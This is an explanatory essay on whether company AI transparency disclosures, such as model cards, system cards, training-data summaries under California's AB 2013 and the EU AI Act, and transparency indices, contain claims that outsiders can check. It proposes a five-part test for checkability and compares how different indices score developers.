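# Do company AI transparency disclosures contain checkable claims?

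## What companies publish about their AI and what makes a claim checkable

AI transparency disclosures are the documents and figures that companies publish about what their AI systems are for, what data went into them, how well they perform and what could go wrong. Developers, which build AI models and products, write most of them. Deployers, which are organisations such as employers and hospitals that use AI in their own work, write others. Companies publish some disclosures by choice and others because laws now require them to, including in California and the European Union.

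The length of a company's disclosure is a poor guide to how much of it an outsider can test, because even a two-hundred-page report may contain few statements that anyone could prove wrong. Disclosures should therefore be assessed claim by claim. A claim is checkable if it is precise enough that evidence could show it to be false, and if some named party other than the company can obtain that evidence.

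### The documents and their readers

A model card is a short document that describes a model's intended uses, training, performance and limits. Developers write it for people who might build on the model, who are often developers themselves. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) describes engineers on model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face who both supply their own models and build other people's models into their products.

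A system card is longer and accompanies the release of a model or product, setting out the safety tests and the reasoning behind the release. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises from the interaction of data, model and product, not from the model alone. Companies use the label for different kinds of document. OpenAI and Anthropic use it for technical reports on new models, full of test results. Meta has used it for 22 explanations written for ordinary users, on topics such as how Facebook and Instagram rank posts. Microsoft calls its nearest equivalent a Transparency Note.

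A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches a stated threshold. Governments and outside safety researchers are the main readers. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) report in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that twelve leading companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025.

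Training-data summaries describe the data used to train a model. They are meant to help copyright holders and people whose personal details may be in that data. California's AB 2013 and the EU AI Act both require them. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces these rules partly to academics who campaigned for "nutrition facts" for AI.

Two other kinds of disclosure, bias audits and marketing figures, usually concern a finished product. A bias audit compares a system's results across groups, for instance the rates at which a hiring tool recommends men and women. An employer or vendor commissions the audit, which is meant for job applicants and regulators. A marketing figure is a number in an advertisement or on a sales page, such as "99% accurate", aimed at buyers.

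### Datasheets, model cards and verifiable claims

Much of this follows the electronics industry, where every component comes with a datasheet of its test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for the data that trains AI. Each datasheet would record a dataset's original purpose, contents, collection method and suitable uses.

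Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, extended the idea to trained models. They complained that people discovered serious errors only after companies had put systems into use. In one of their examples, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student, found that commercial face recognition software failed to detect her face. They wanted one or two pages for each model, giving its version, intended and unsuitable uses, performance measures, test data, and results for each demographic group with confidence intervals. They also wanted test data that third parties could use.

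Mitchell and colleagues included an example card for a program that detects smiles, which they tested on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. The card lists four error rates by age and sex, with 95% confidence intervals. Anyone with the program and the photographs could rerun the test. But they acknowledged that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". They doubted that any standard format would soon prevent misleading cards, and recommended outside audits as well.

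Two years later, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), by 59 authors from companies, universities and research institutes, addressed that weak point. It started from the ethics principles that AI companies had been adopting, which outsiders could not hold them to. It asked developers to make verifiable claims, defined as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely. This definition does not require mathematical proof. The paper judged that claims about AI development were "often too vague to be assessed" with the information the public had.

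### A test with five parts

Falsifiability is a demanding standard but an abstract one. The details that Mitchell and colleagues put on a card make it concrete, and so does a proposal from Vishwarupe and colleagues that researchers attach a "scope statement" to every safety claim, covering the system, the test environment, the surrounding software and the uncertainty. Put together, these give a test that anyone can apply to a sentence. The claim must:

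1. name the system and its version;
2. define what it measures;
3. give a value or a threshold;
4. state the conditions of the test;
5. rest on evidence that someone outside the company can obtain.

The version matters because a model can change while keeping the same name. Mitchell and colleagues drafted a second card for a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but version 5 performed much more evenly. The statement "the classifier treats these groups fairly" would be roughly right about version 5 but wrong about version 1.

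Definitions matter because a word like "accurate" can cover several kinds of error. The smile detector's "smiling" labels were wrong more often for older men than for other groups. For men as a whole, the more common error was missing real smiles. A company could base its accuracy claim on whichever error rate looked better.

When a claim states a value, readers can dispute it and catch mistakes. Vishwarupe and colleagues include an invented claim that a training method "reduces refusal-rate" on a set of harmful prompts from 71% to 94%. Readers can see from the figures that this is an increase.

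Another of their invented claims depends on several test conditions. The model is a release candidate altered to refuse less, and it runs offline with its safety filters off and no additional tools. Nobody has estimated the automated judge's error rate. Changing any of these conditions may change the score, so a second tester's different result refutes the claim only if the conditions match.

Four invented sentences about an imaginary model called Larkspur show the test at work:

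- **A.** "We take safety seriously."
- **B.** "Our assistant is 98% accurate."
- **C.** "In offline, single-prompt tests with its safety filters off, Larkspur 2.1 refused 96% of the 1,200 requests in our internal weapons test. We count an answer as a refusal if it contains no usable instructions."
- **D.** "Larkspur 2.1, in its 3 March release, correctly answered 412 of the 500 questions in a public civics test (82.4%, 95% confidence interval 79% to 86%), with one attempt per question and no web access. The questions, the answer key, our scoring code and all 500 answers are online, and researchers can query this version."

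| Sentence | System and version | Measure | Value or threshold | Conditions | Obtainable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| B | fails | fails | passes | fails | fails |
| C | passes | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| D | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |

No event could contradict sentence A, so a company could repeat it even after a disaster. Sentence B is ambiguous, although it looks much more informative. The 98% might be the share of correct answers, correctly transcribed words or satisfied customers, and the assistant might be last year's version.

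Outsiders cannot check Sentence C, even though it reads like science. Suppose a researcher writes 1,200 weapons requests of her own and Larkspur refuses only 80% of them. The company can reply that her requests were different, and she cannot show otherwise without seeing theirs. The company could not make that reply to a test of Sentence D. But D is the only one of the four that can stop being checkable, because nobody can put the questions to version 2.1 again if the company withdraws it.

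### Who can do the checking

Even for sentence D, what can be checked depends on who is checking. Anyone with a laptop can rescore the 500 posted answers, but only someone who can query Larkspur 2.1 can confirm that the answers came from it. Calling a claim "checkable" therefore requires saying who can check it: the public, working from published material; a researcher with access to the model; an auditor or regulator with confidential access to data and internal records; or the company alone.

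How well a claim about training data can be checked depends on who is checking. Suppose a developer states that it used no personal data. A researcher can try to get the model to produce personal details. If none appear, that proves little, because a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it. Even personal details that do appear are not quite conclusive, since Shen and colleagues cite work in which models produced, word for word, passages that were absent from their training data. A regulator with the dataset can check the claim far more reliably. Access to the model doesn't help anyone check a statement about the pay of the workers who labelled the data. Shen and colleagues expect that regulators may have to rely on complaints from people who know such a statement is wrong.

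A regulator may be able to test a claim even when the company has not published the information needed to check it. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) points out that the EU AI Act provides for disclosure to the government and to client companies, though the index counts only what companies disclose publicly.

The remaining claims, which only the company can check, fail the test. Companies sometimes have a good reason for secrecy. For example, a set of questions that tests a model's knowledge of biological weapons could itself be dangerous. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this, but say the company should then claim less. In their view, evidence that no outsider may examine, even in confidence, can serve as background but cannot support a conclusion such as "below the danger threshold". This seems right, because the reader is equally unable to check the claim whether the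 motive for withholding evidence is good or bad.

### Results, conclusions and promises

These documents also contain both descriptive claims, which report measured results, and normative claims, which conclude that a system is safe enough, below a risk threshold or adequately protected. Vishwarupe and colleagues treat a score as descriptive until someone uses it to argue that a model should be released, that it has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or that a safeguard is adequate. They wrote this rule for conference papers, but it also applies to system cards. For example, "The model refused 94% of harmful prompts" is a descriptive claim, but it supports a normative one when it is offered as a reason to release the model.

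An outsider with the prompts can rerun the test behind the 94% figure, but that won't establish whether 94% is enough. A company can partly address this by publishing its threshold in advance. Outsiders can then check a claim such as "the score was below 5%" like any other result, and debate whether 5% was the right threshold. Brundage and colleagues recommend a practice from nuclear and aviation safety, where engineers write out the claim, the evidence and the argument that connects them. Evaluating that argument still requires judgement, but critics can see which step to challenge.

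Promises about future conduct are a third common type of claim. Of the six sample claims that Brundage and colleagues list, five begin with some form of "we will". A new promise has no result to test yet, so an outsider can check only whether it names an action, a deadline and a record that will later show what happened. "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" could pass this test if the protocols are in writing and an auditor can see the access logs, but "We will act in a way that aligns with society's interests" could not pass it now or later.

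### What checkability does not guarantee

A checkable claim may be false. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) randomly sampled food products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, as Shen and colleagues recount. Those labels were checkable because each stated a quantity that a laboratory could measure in a named product. A developer may also truthfully report that everyone whose data it used had agreed, but nobody could confirm this by querying the model.

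A document can also be complete without being checkable. Completeness is the share of expected items on which a document gives any information, testable or not. The toxicity card has an entry under "Training Data", so a scorer who counts filled sections would give it credit. But the entry describes the data as proprietary and names a couple of sources only in general terms, so an outsider can test almost nothing in it. The same pattern appears across the industry. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their openness and found that they tend to publish evaluation results, but often with too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them.

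A claim can be checkable and true but still not very useful. The toxicity card reports scores on an open test set of artificial sentences, so a researcher could run the test again. But Mitchell and colleagues note on the card that these sentences cover only a narrow range of comments, so confirming every score wouldn't show how the classifier handles a real argument on a news site. Similarly, if the civics questions were in Larkspur's training data, its 82.4% may reflect memory more than knowledge. Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately discloses such overlap.

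### Seeing is not knowing

Some critics doubt that disclosure achieves much even when it is precise. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) argues that people wrongly equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. Google's engineers had full access to their photo software and still could not pinpoint why it had labelled Black people as gorillas. Systems that keep learning also change after they are inspected, and disclosure changes behaviour only in organisations that fear exposure. Crawford is not hostile to documentation, having co-written *Datasheets for Datasets*.

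Flaws can go unnoticed for years even in software whose code is public. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw that entered OpenSSL, the security code behind hundreds of thousands of web servers, in 2011. Everyone could read the code, thousands of skilled programmers worked with it, and everyone agreed on what it should do, but it still took about two and a half years for anyone to find the flaw.

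Part of this criticism does not apply to checkable claims. A person can rerun the smile detector on the CelebA photographs and count its mistakes without knowing how the program works. The worry about changing systems is a reason to insist on version numbers. The point about attention and power still holds, because someone has to check the claims and someone has to act on what they find. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom?* that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience.

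Defenders of transparency mostly accept this. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) treats transparency as a prerequisite for accountability, but acknowledges that organisations often keep their bad practices unless the public or the government presses them. The 2024 edition looks to outside experts, independent auditors and the communities that the technology affects. Shen and colleagues say more bluntly that transparency is "only useful insofar as it can be effectively audited and enforced". Their history of food labels supports this. After finding those wrong vitamin figures, the FDA stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

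AI has no established inspection body either. Commenters on the draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) said that third-party evaluation is immature and lacks agreed standards, and that evaluators often don't have access to the models they are supposed to examine. For many claims, then, the party named as able to obtain the evidence can't do so in practice.

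## Completeness of model cards and other AI documentation

Completeness is the easiest property of a disclosure to measure, because a scorer needs only the documents and a list of what they should contain. Researchers start with the list, whose items they usually call indicators. They then collect the company's documents, score each indicator and add up the points.

Each step involves choices that can change the result. If a developer states which chips it trained a model on but not how many, one researcher may give it the point for describing its hardware. Another may require both the type and the number and give it nothing, and a third may not ask about hardware at all. Researchers usually choose the items on the list to suit their purpose. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for German public bodies, takes its documentation items from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose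 AI, a guide to complying with the AI Act. *MÖVE* argues that an agency without adequate documentation must assess a model's risks itself.

### Model cards on Hugging Face

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the model cards on Hugging Face as of October 2022, so the figures are dated. Of the site's 74,970 models, 32,111 (about 43%) had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A program searched each card for keywords that marked a section as filled in, such as "CO2" for environmental impact.

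| Section | Filled in, all cards | Filled in, 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually described how they had trained a model but seldom how well it worked. Liang and colleagues found performance scores in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections that developers had filled in, or about 4% of all cards.

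Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of filled-in limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model was not meant for production use. No test could prove such a warning wrong, though it may be sensible advice.

Software wrote most of the 639 environmental sections. Of these, 542 matched the templates of AutoNLP or AutoTrain, tools that build a model and write part of its card. A figure that a tool logs may well be more accurate than one a person types from memory, but a keyword search cannot distinguish the two.

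Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which one of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote new cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each, so a single writer could quickly fill in missing documentation for other people's models. Over the next three weeks, downloads of these models rose moderately compared with those of 92 similar models, which suggests that users value model cards.

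Puhlfürß and colleagues compared ten model cards with 43 requirements they drew from AI ethics guidelines. Earlier researchers had praised five of the cards, and the other five belonged to models trending in early 2025. All ten included some information on the quality of the training or evaluation. Only one gave details of an audit, and none described security measures against outside threats.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

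The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team led from Stanford launched in 2023, scores developers of foundation models instead of individual model cards. Foundation models are large general models on which companies build many different products. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored each developer's leading model on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company handles misuse.

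Two team members scored every item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores and supply more information, which raised the average by almost ten points.

| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score | Who drafted the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | Index team |
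| Google | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | – | 26 | Index team |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Index team |
| Midjourney | – | 14 | Index team |
| xAI | – | 14 | Index team |

IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. IBM's score suggests that companies have a good deal of choice about what to disclose, despite the real pressures from competition and lawsuits that they often cite as reasons for withholding information.

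### Why the average fell

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in the 2025 edition, which is still the latest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the drop among its highlights, and *MÖVE* takes it as a sign that companies release models faster than they can document them.

Most of the fall comes from a change in which companies were scored. Five companies that took part in 2024 dropped out of the 2025 edition, and the published averages imply that their average score had been about 63. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged less than 22. The average for the nine companies present in both years fell from 55.3 to 49.2, or about six points, compared with seventeen points for the overall average.

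Even that six-point fall is not a like-for-like comparison, because Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the old indicators unchanged. They adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones, often with a stricter standard. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 for a clear but incomplete description of several capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Mistral also accounts for much of the fall. It stopped submitting its own report, and its new leading model, unlike the previous one, could not be downloaded. Without Mistral, the remaining eight companies fell by only about two points.

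Large gains at IBM and Writer hide a decline among the other seven companies, whose average score fell from 54 to 39. Some companies stopped disclosing specific facts. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data, which it had put at 1.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process). Meta had reported using 16,000 chips of a named type, but for its newer model it gave the type and the total hours without the number of chips. These omissions make the companies' claims harder to check, and changes to the indicators don't explain them.

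Scores also depend on whether a company cooperates. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to the home page of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while those whose reports the index team wrote averaged 25. Part of this gap comes from companies putting previously unpublished facts into their reports, but secretive companies are probably also less willing to write one. On six indicators where the evidence is necessarily public, such as downloadable model weights, the cooperating companies still scored higher, 4.6 points to 3.5.

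### Thirty AI agents

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks, such as browsing websites or editing files, with limited human involvement. A company can build an agent on another company's model, so a thorough system card for the model may cover very little of the agent. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for documentation of the agents themselves. They filled in 45 fields for each of 30 widely used agents, using public material and correspondence with developers. They recorded what they found without scoring it, marking a field "None found" when they found nothing and "None" when they confirmed that a feature did not exist.

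The University of Cambridge's announcement of the results, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, lists 198 of the 1,350 fields as having no public information. The paper gives the number as 227. By either count, developers had published something for more than 80% of the fields.

That total is misleading because the gaps cluster in the fields that matter most for safety. Staufer and colleagues found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety fields. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information on third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The researchers invited every company to correct its entry, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

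A filled field may not contain much either. The average entry is 14 words long. HubSpot, which sells tools for building business agents, reports that the security firm PacketLabs tried to break into its agent product, which is enough to fill a field, but HubSpot does not publish the method or results. An outsider could perhaps confirm with PacketLabs that the test took place, but could not learn what the firm found.

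### Scoring by machine

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) used language models to do the scoring. They first read the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and counted 947 different section names. Usage information appeared under 97 labels, and licence information under eight.

This variety complicates any automated count. A keyword search like the one Liang and colleagues used will miss a section with an unfamiliar name, so some of the sections they counted as empty may have been elsewhere on the card. Mamirov and colleagues found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of their 100 cards, while Liang and colleagues found an evaluation section in 15.4% of theirs. The studies used different cards from different years, so the gap does not establish a trend, but differing definitions probably account for some of it.

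Mamirov and colleagues then drew up a scoring scheme based on the EU AI Act's documentation requirements and the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The paper's text describes 23 items, but the published table lists 36. Safety evaluation counts for 25% of the score, and critical risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, count for 20%. For each item, a search engine collects public documents. Three language models each label the information as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the majority label is used.

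Scoring 50 models this way cost less than three dollars. The models lost the most points on deception, 148 of a possible 200 (four per model). Several large developers, including xAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta, scored about 80%, while most others scored below 60%.

### The two scores for xAI

xAI therefore scores about 80% in the Atlas and 14 out of 100 in the Index, although both appeared in December 2025. The difference has several possible causes, and they do not all carry the same weight.

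The lists of indicators explain some of the difference. The Index's published breakdown shows that xAI earned four of its 14 points for information about the model's release, three for its policy on how the model should behave, three for its rules for users, two for protections for products built on the model, and one each for computing and capabilities. It earned none for training data. In the Index, a company that discloses nothing about what went into its model loses 34 points. In the Atlas, training data, hardware, software and energy use carry only 20 points in total, so a developer could disclose nothing about them and still score 80. The Atlas also gives 11 points for basics such as the developer's name, the version number, and the kinds of input and output the model handles.

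Differences in weighting don't explain the gap between xAI's scores on the Atlas and the Index. The Atlas gives 45% of its score to safety and critical risks, while only ten of the Index's 100 indicators deal with risks and the measures built into the model to reduce them. xAI scored zero on all ten. If Wan and colleagues had given safety as much weight as the Atlas does, xAI's Index score would have been lower and the gap wider.

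The choice of model probably matters more. Stanford CRFM (2025), which runs the Index, lists Grok 3 as the xAI model it scored. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the Grok 4.1 card, which xAI published in November 2025 and which discusses refusals, dangerous uses and resistance to attack. They do not specify which Grok models went into xAI's average. If the newer ones did, xAI's Atlas score includes credit for documents that did not exist when the Index team gathered its evidence.

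Both teams worked from public material, since xAI did not submit a report to the Index. But the Index team accepted only what xAI had published. The Atlas's search also covers blog posts and code repositories, with no stated rule that the developer must have written them.

The Atlas also scored more leniently, because its middle label gives partial credit for vague information, while an Index indicator gives full credit or none. The three language models judge the same search results, so one misleading page could lead all three to the wrong score. Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human scorers.

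Wan and colleagues did compare people with a machine, but only at finding information. For the average company, their search agent found information that people had missed on 13 indicators and missed information that people had found on eight. It also returned passages that only looked relevant, which experts had to remove. The Atlas has no person checking at that stage, and such mistakes would raise its scores.

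Anthropic and Meta also score about 80% in the Atlas but much lower in the Index, at 46 and 31. This suggests that the Atlas is generally the easier test, and that xAI benefited further from having a newer card. Confirming this would require scoring the same Grok model against both lists.

### What a completeness score says about checkability

A low completeness score is more informative about checkability than a high one, because the public has no claim to check if a company has published nothing on a topic. In the study of agents, at most 105 of the 240 safety fields could contain a checkable claim. Finding out how many do would require reading each entry.

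IBM's near-perfect score shows why. It earned one point for stating that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million to build, including $4 million for data processing. The claim is precise, but an outsider would need IBM's accounts to test it. It earned another point for publishing safety test results, such as 0.85 for explicit content and 0.81 for leaking personal information. IBM lets anyone download its models and releases the code and prompts for these tests, so a researcher could run them again. The two disclosures add the same amount to IBM's total. (A careful researcher would also notice that the quoted results are for Granite 3.0, while the Index lists Granite 3.3 as the model it scored.)

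A company can earn a point without disclosing the fact itself. Some developers rent their computers and do not know how much energy the machines used. Wan and colleagues give the point if the developer admits this and names the supplier that does know. They usually also give it if a contract forbids disclosure and the developer explains the restriction. This is fair to companies, since it does not penalise them for information they don't have or can't release, but it means that the total score is not a count of the facts disclosed.

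A few indicators measure checkability directly. In 2025, Wan and colleagues began counting an evaluation as reproducible only if its code and prompts were published. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM met the new standard for those tests. Four published risk evaluations at release, and only IBM's met the standard. No company met it for tests of whether safeguards work. Across these three indicators, the 13 companies earned three of a possible 39 points. That total is more informative about checkability than the overall average.

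The Atlas has no equivalent. Its top label requires specific and substantive information, but not evidence that an outsider can obtain. xAI could therefore have received its 80% for a document full of precise results that nobody else can reproduce.

The Index team judges whether a disclosure satisfies an indicator, and the Atlas uses language models to score how detailed the text is. Neither score measures whether the disclosure is true, so a company that invented a plausible figure could get full marks on both.

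### Whether scoring leads companies to disclose more

The best defence of these indices is that they change what companies publish. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the same 100 indicators from 2023 but asked developers to submit reports instead of searching for the information themselves. The average score rose from 37 to 58. The eight companies included in both years all improved, by an average of 19 points, with gains ranging from one point for OpenAI to 50 for AI21 Labs.

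Some of that rise might only mean that companies know where to find their own documents. To account for this, the team counted new disclosures and found that the average company had released previously unpublished information bearing on 16.6 indicators. Companies put this information in reports that the Index had requested, so the request very likely made a difference.

Bommasani and colleagues are cautious about claiming more, because companies rarely explain why they change their practices. They point to a parallel in face recognition, where researchers reported large gaps between demographic groups in the accuracy of three commercial systems. A year later, the gaps had narrowed considerably in all three, but two systems that the first study had not covered still had large gaps. Comparing the two sets of systems is more convincing than a simple before-and-after, although it concerns product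 errors rather than disclosure.

The new information varied in value. Several companies stated in their 2024 reports that they had used no human labour to create training data, which an outsider would struggle to confirm. The gains also did not always last. AI21 Labs, the company that improved most in 2024, published its computing, energy and carbon figures that year but omitted them the next.

Still, the Index continued to have some effect in 2025. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they protect their models from theft, despite promising the US government that they would protect them. In the 2025 edition, 8 of 13 companies described their measures, and Wan and colleagues credit the Index with prompting some of those disclosures. The researchers can also keep raising the standard, as they did with reproducibility, but each increase makes scores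 harder to compare with the previous year's.

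## Boilerplate statements and training-data summaries

A developer can fill every section on a scorer's list with sentences that contain nothing specific to it. Readers can detect this boilerplate by asking whether a competitor could publish the same sentence and be equally right. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) describes the company's sources as "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets", a phrase almost any company that trains language models could publish. A list of the datasets by name would be wrong for nearly every company except Inflection.

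A sentence can pass this test and still be impossible to check. Inflection also writes that its data serves a mission to create models that "unite emotional intelligence (EQ) and raw intelligence (IQ)". Few rivals would publish that sentence, but no evidence could show it to be false.

A boilerplate statement can still be checkable. OpenAI and Anthropic both write that their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for them, respect robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the crawlers it wants to keep out. The two companies could swap these sentences without anyone noticing, but a website's owner can check either claim by disallowing the crawler in robots.txt and then looking for its visits in the server's log. The substitution test therefore shows whether a sentence distinguishes one company from another, not whether anyone can check it.

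Reading thousands of documents this way would take too long, so researchers who study company reports rely on measures a computer can calculate. Some calculate what share of a document's short phrases, often four words long, also appear in most competitors' documents. Others compare a company's document with the previous year's, reasoning that text that stays the same while the business changes probably describes neither year. Others count names, dates and amounts per hundred words. Annual reports suit these methods because many companies file the same kind of document every year.

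Training-data summaries show how each measure can go wrong. OpenAI tells Californians that it uses "data that may be protected by copyright", while Google's datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". The two phrases mean much the same thing but share no four-word sequence, so a program that matches phrases would miss the similarity. Stability can also mislead, because a repeated statement may simply be true each time. OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra use the same sentence, with only the model's name changed, to state that the model is not a modification of an earlier one. A program that counts specific details would count OpenAI's citation of "California Civil Code Section 1798.140", which gives no information about the data.

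### What companies posted under AB 2013

California's AB 2013, now section 3111 of the state's Civil Code, requires developers to post documentation about their training data before they offer Californians a generative AI system or a substantial modification of one. It applies to systems released since the start of 2022, and the first deadline was 1 January 2026. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, counts twelve categories of required information. They include the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned it, and whether it contains copyrighted, personal or AI-generated (synthetic) material.

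The bill became vaguer as legislators amended it. According to Shen and colleagues, industry groups objected to an early version, partly to protect trade secrets, and legislators reduced the requirement from "a description" of the datasets to "a high-level summary". They later let developers give general ranges for the number of data points, and limited the bill to generative AI.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is about 270 words long and covers all the generative AI systems the company offers in California. It names no dataset, website or model version. The statement "We use a variety of techniques to process our datasets" is true of every developer.

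Google's statement is similarly brief and covers services from Ads and Search to YouTube and Gemini. It is slightly more definite than OpenAI's, because it says that some of Google's datasets "include aggregate consumer information and/or personal information", whereas OpenAI writes that some of its data "may include" such information. The statute requires developers to say whether their datasets include it. Google does say so, but OpenAI's wording would be true whatever its datasets contained.

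Shen and colleagues find Anthropic's document the most detailed of the three. It tries to address every item in the statute and gives some information about how the company acquires and processes data. But they conclude that none of the three is specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data. xAI has sued to overturn the law.

Companies and legislators share the blame for how similar these answers are. Copyright applies automatically to almost anything a person writes, draws or records, so any dataset gathered from the open web will contain copyrighted work. If developers only have to say whether their data includes any, every large developer can truthfully give the same answer. To distinguish between companies, legislators would have to ask something narrower, such as which publishers a developer has licences from.

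The disclosures are probably alike partly because developers copy one another. The law firm Goodwin (2026) observed that many developers seemed to be waiting for OpenAI and Anthropic to post their documents, and would probably base their own on them. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) took the first filings as a sign that companies would comply by giving broad descriptions and withholding dataset details.

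OpenAI's statement does contain two precise claims. The company says it started collecting data in "approximately 2018" and first used its datasets to develop systems in 2021. Because the statement gives a date for data collection, readers can compare it with OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written for the EU, which dates the company's web crawling from "approximately March 2013", more than two years before OpenAI existed. Both dates could be right if, for example, OpenAI obtained older web pages that someone else had collected, but the company doesn't explain the difference.

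### The EU's form

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act also requires a summary of training data for every general-purpose AI model, but it gives companies a form to fill in. The European Commission published the form in July 2025, after a consultation that drew more than 430 responses, according to its *General FAQ*.

On the form, developers first give the model's name and version, the types of data and the amount of each. They then describe their sources, which can include public datasets, private datasets, web pages, user data and synthetic data. For web pages, they list their crawlers' names, the collection dates and, according to PYMNTS, the top 10% of domain names by amount of data taken. In the last part, they explain how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

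These questions are much better than California's, because a competitor could rarely give the same list of domain names accurately. But the EU AI Act limits how much detail the Commission can demand. Its Recital 107 calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", to protect trade secrets.

The effect is clearest in the section on size. A developer ticks one of three boxes for text: under 1 billion tokens, from 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. The largest amount in the middle box is 10,000 times the smallest. Open Future, a European think tank that had proposed its own design for the form, criticises these ranges in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* because it had asked for precise figures. Evidence could still refute the claim a developer makes by ticking a box, but only if the developer were wrong by a very large amount.

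### The first five summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI), broke the form into 242 questions. An evaluator scores each answer 1, 0.5 or 0, and important questions carry more weight. The "transparency" score averages how clear, complete, consistent and correct the answers are, and the "usefulness" score averages how easily readers can obtain and understand them.

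By 12 January 2026, five months after the obligation took effect, they had found only five documents to assess. None came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The fifth was a file Microsoft had posted with its Phi-4 model. It resembled the EU form, but Microsoft had not labelled it as a response to the Act.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
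| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Most faults in the top four summaries were easy to fix. SpeakLeash, a Polish open-source project, sent readers to outside papers for details of its datasets. Bria left out its contact details. Hugging Face published its summary as an interactive web page that was hard to save.

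Microsoft's file had more serious problems. Whole sections were missing, including the one on user data. Microsoft also didn't answer the form's question about whether it trained on public data, and instead gave the boilerplate statement that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

These scores measure the quality of the document. Even "correctness" doesn't measure whether the claims are true, because the evaluators had the documents but not the training data. SmolLM scored 42% for correctness on synthetic data, apparently because Hugging Face left out one field and put its contents in the next, although nobody had found those contents to be untrue.

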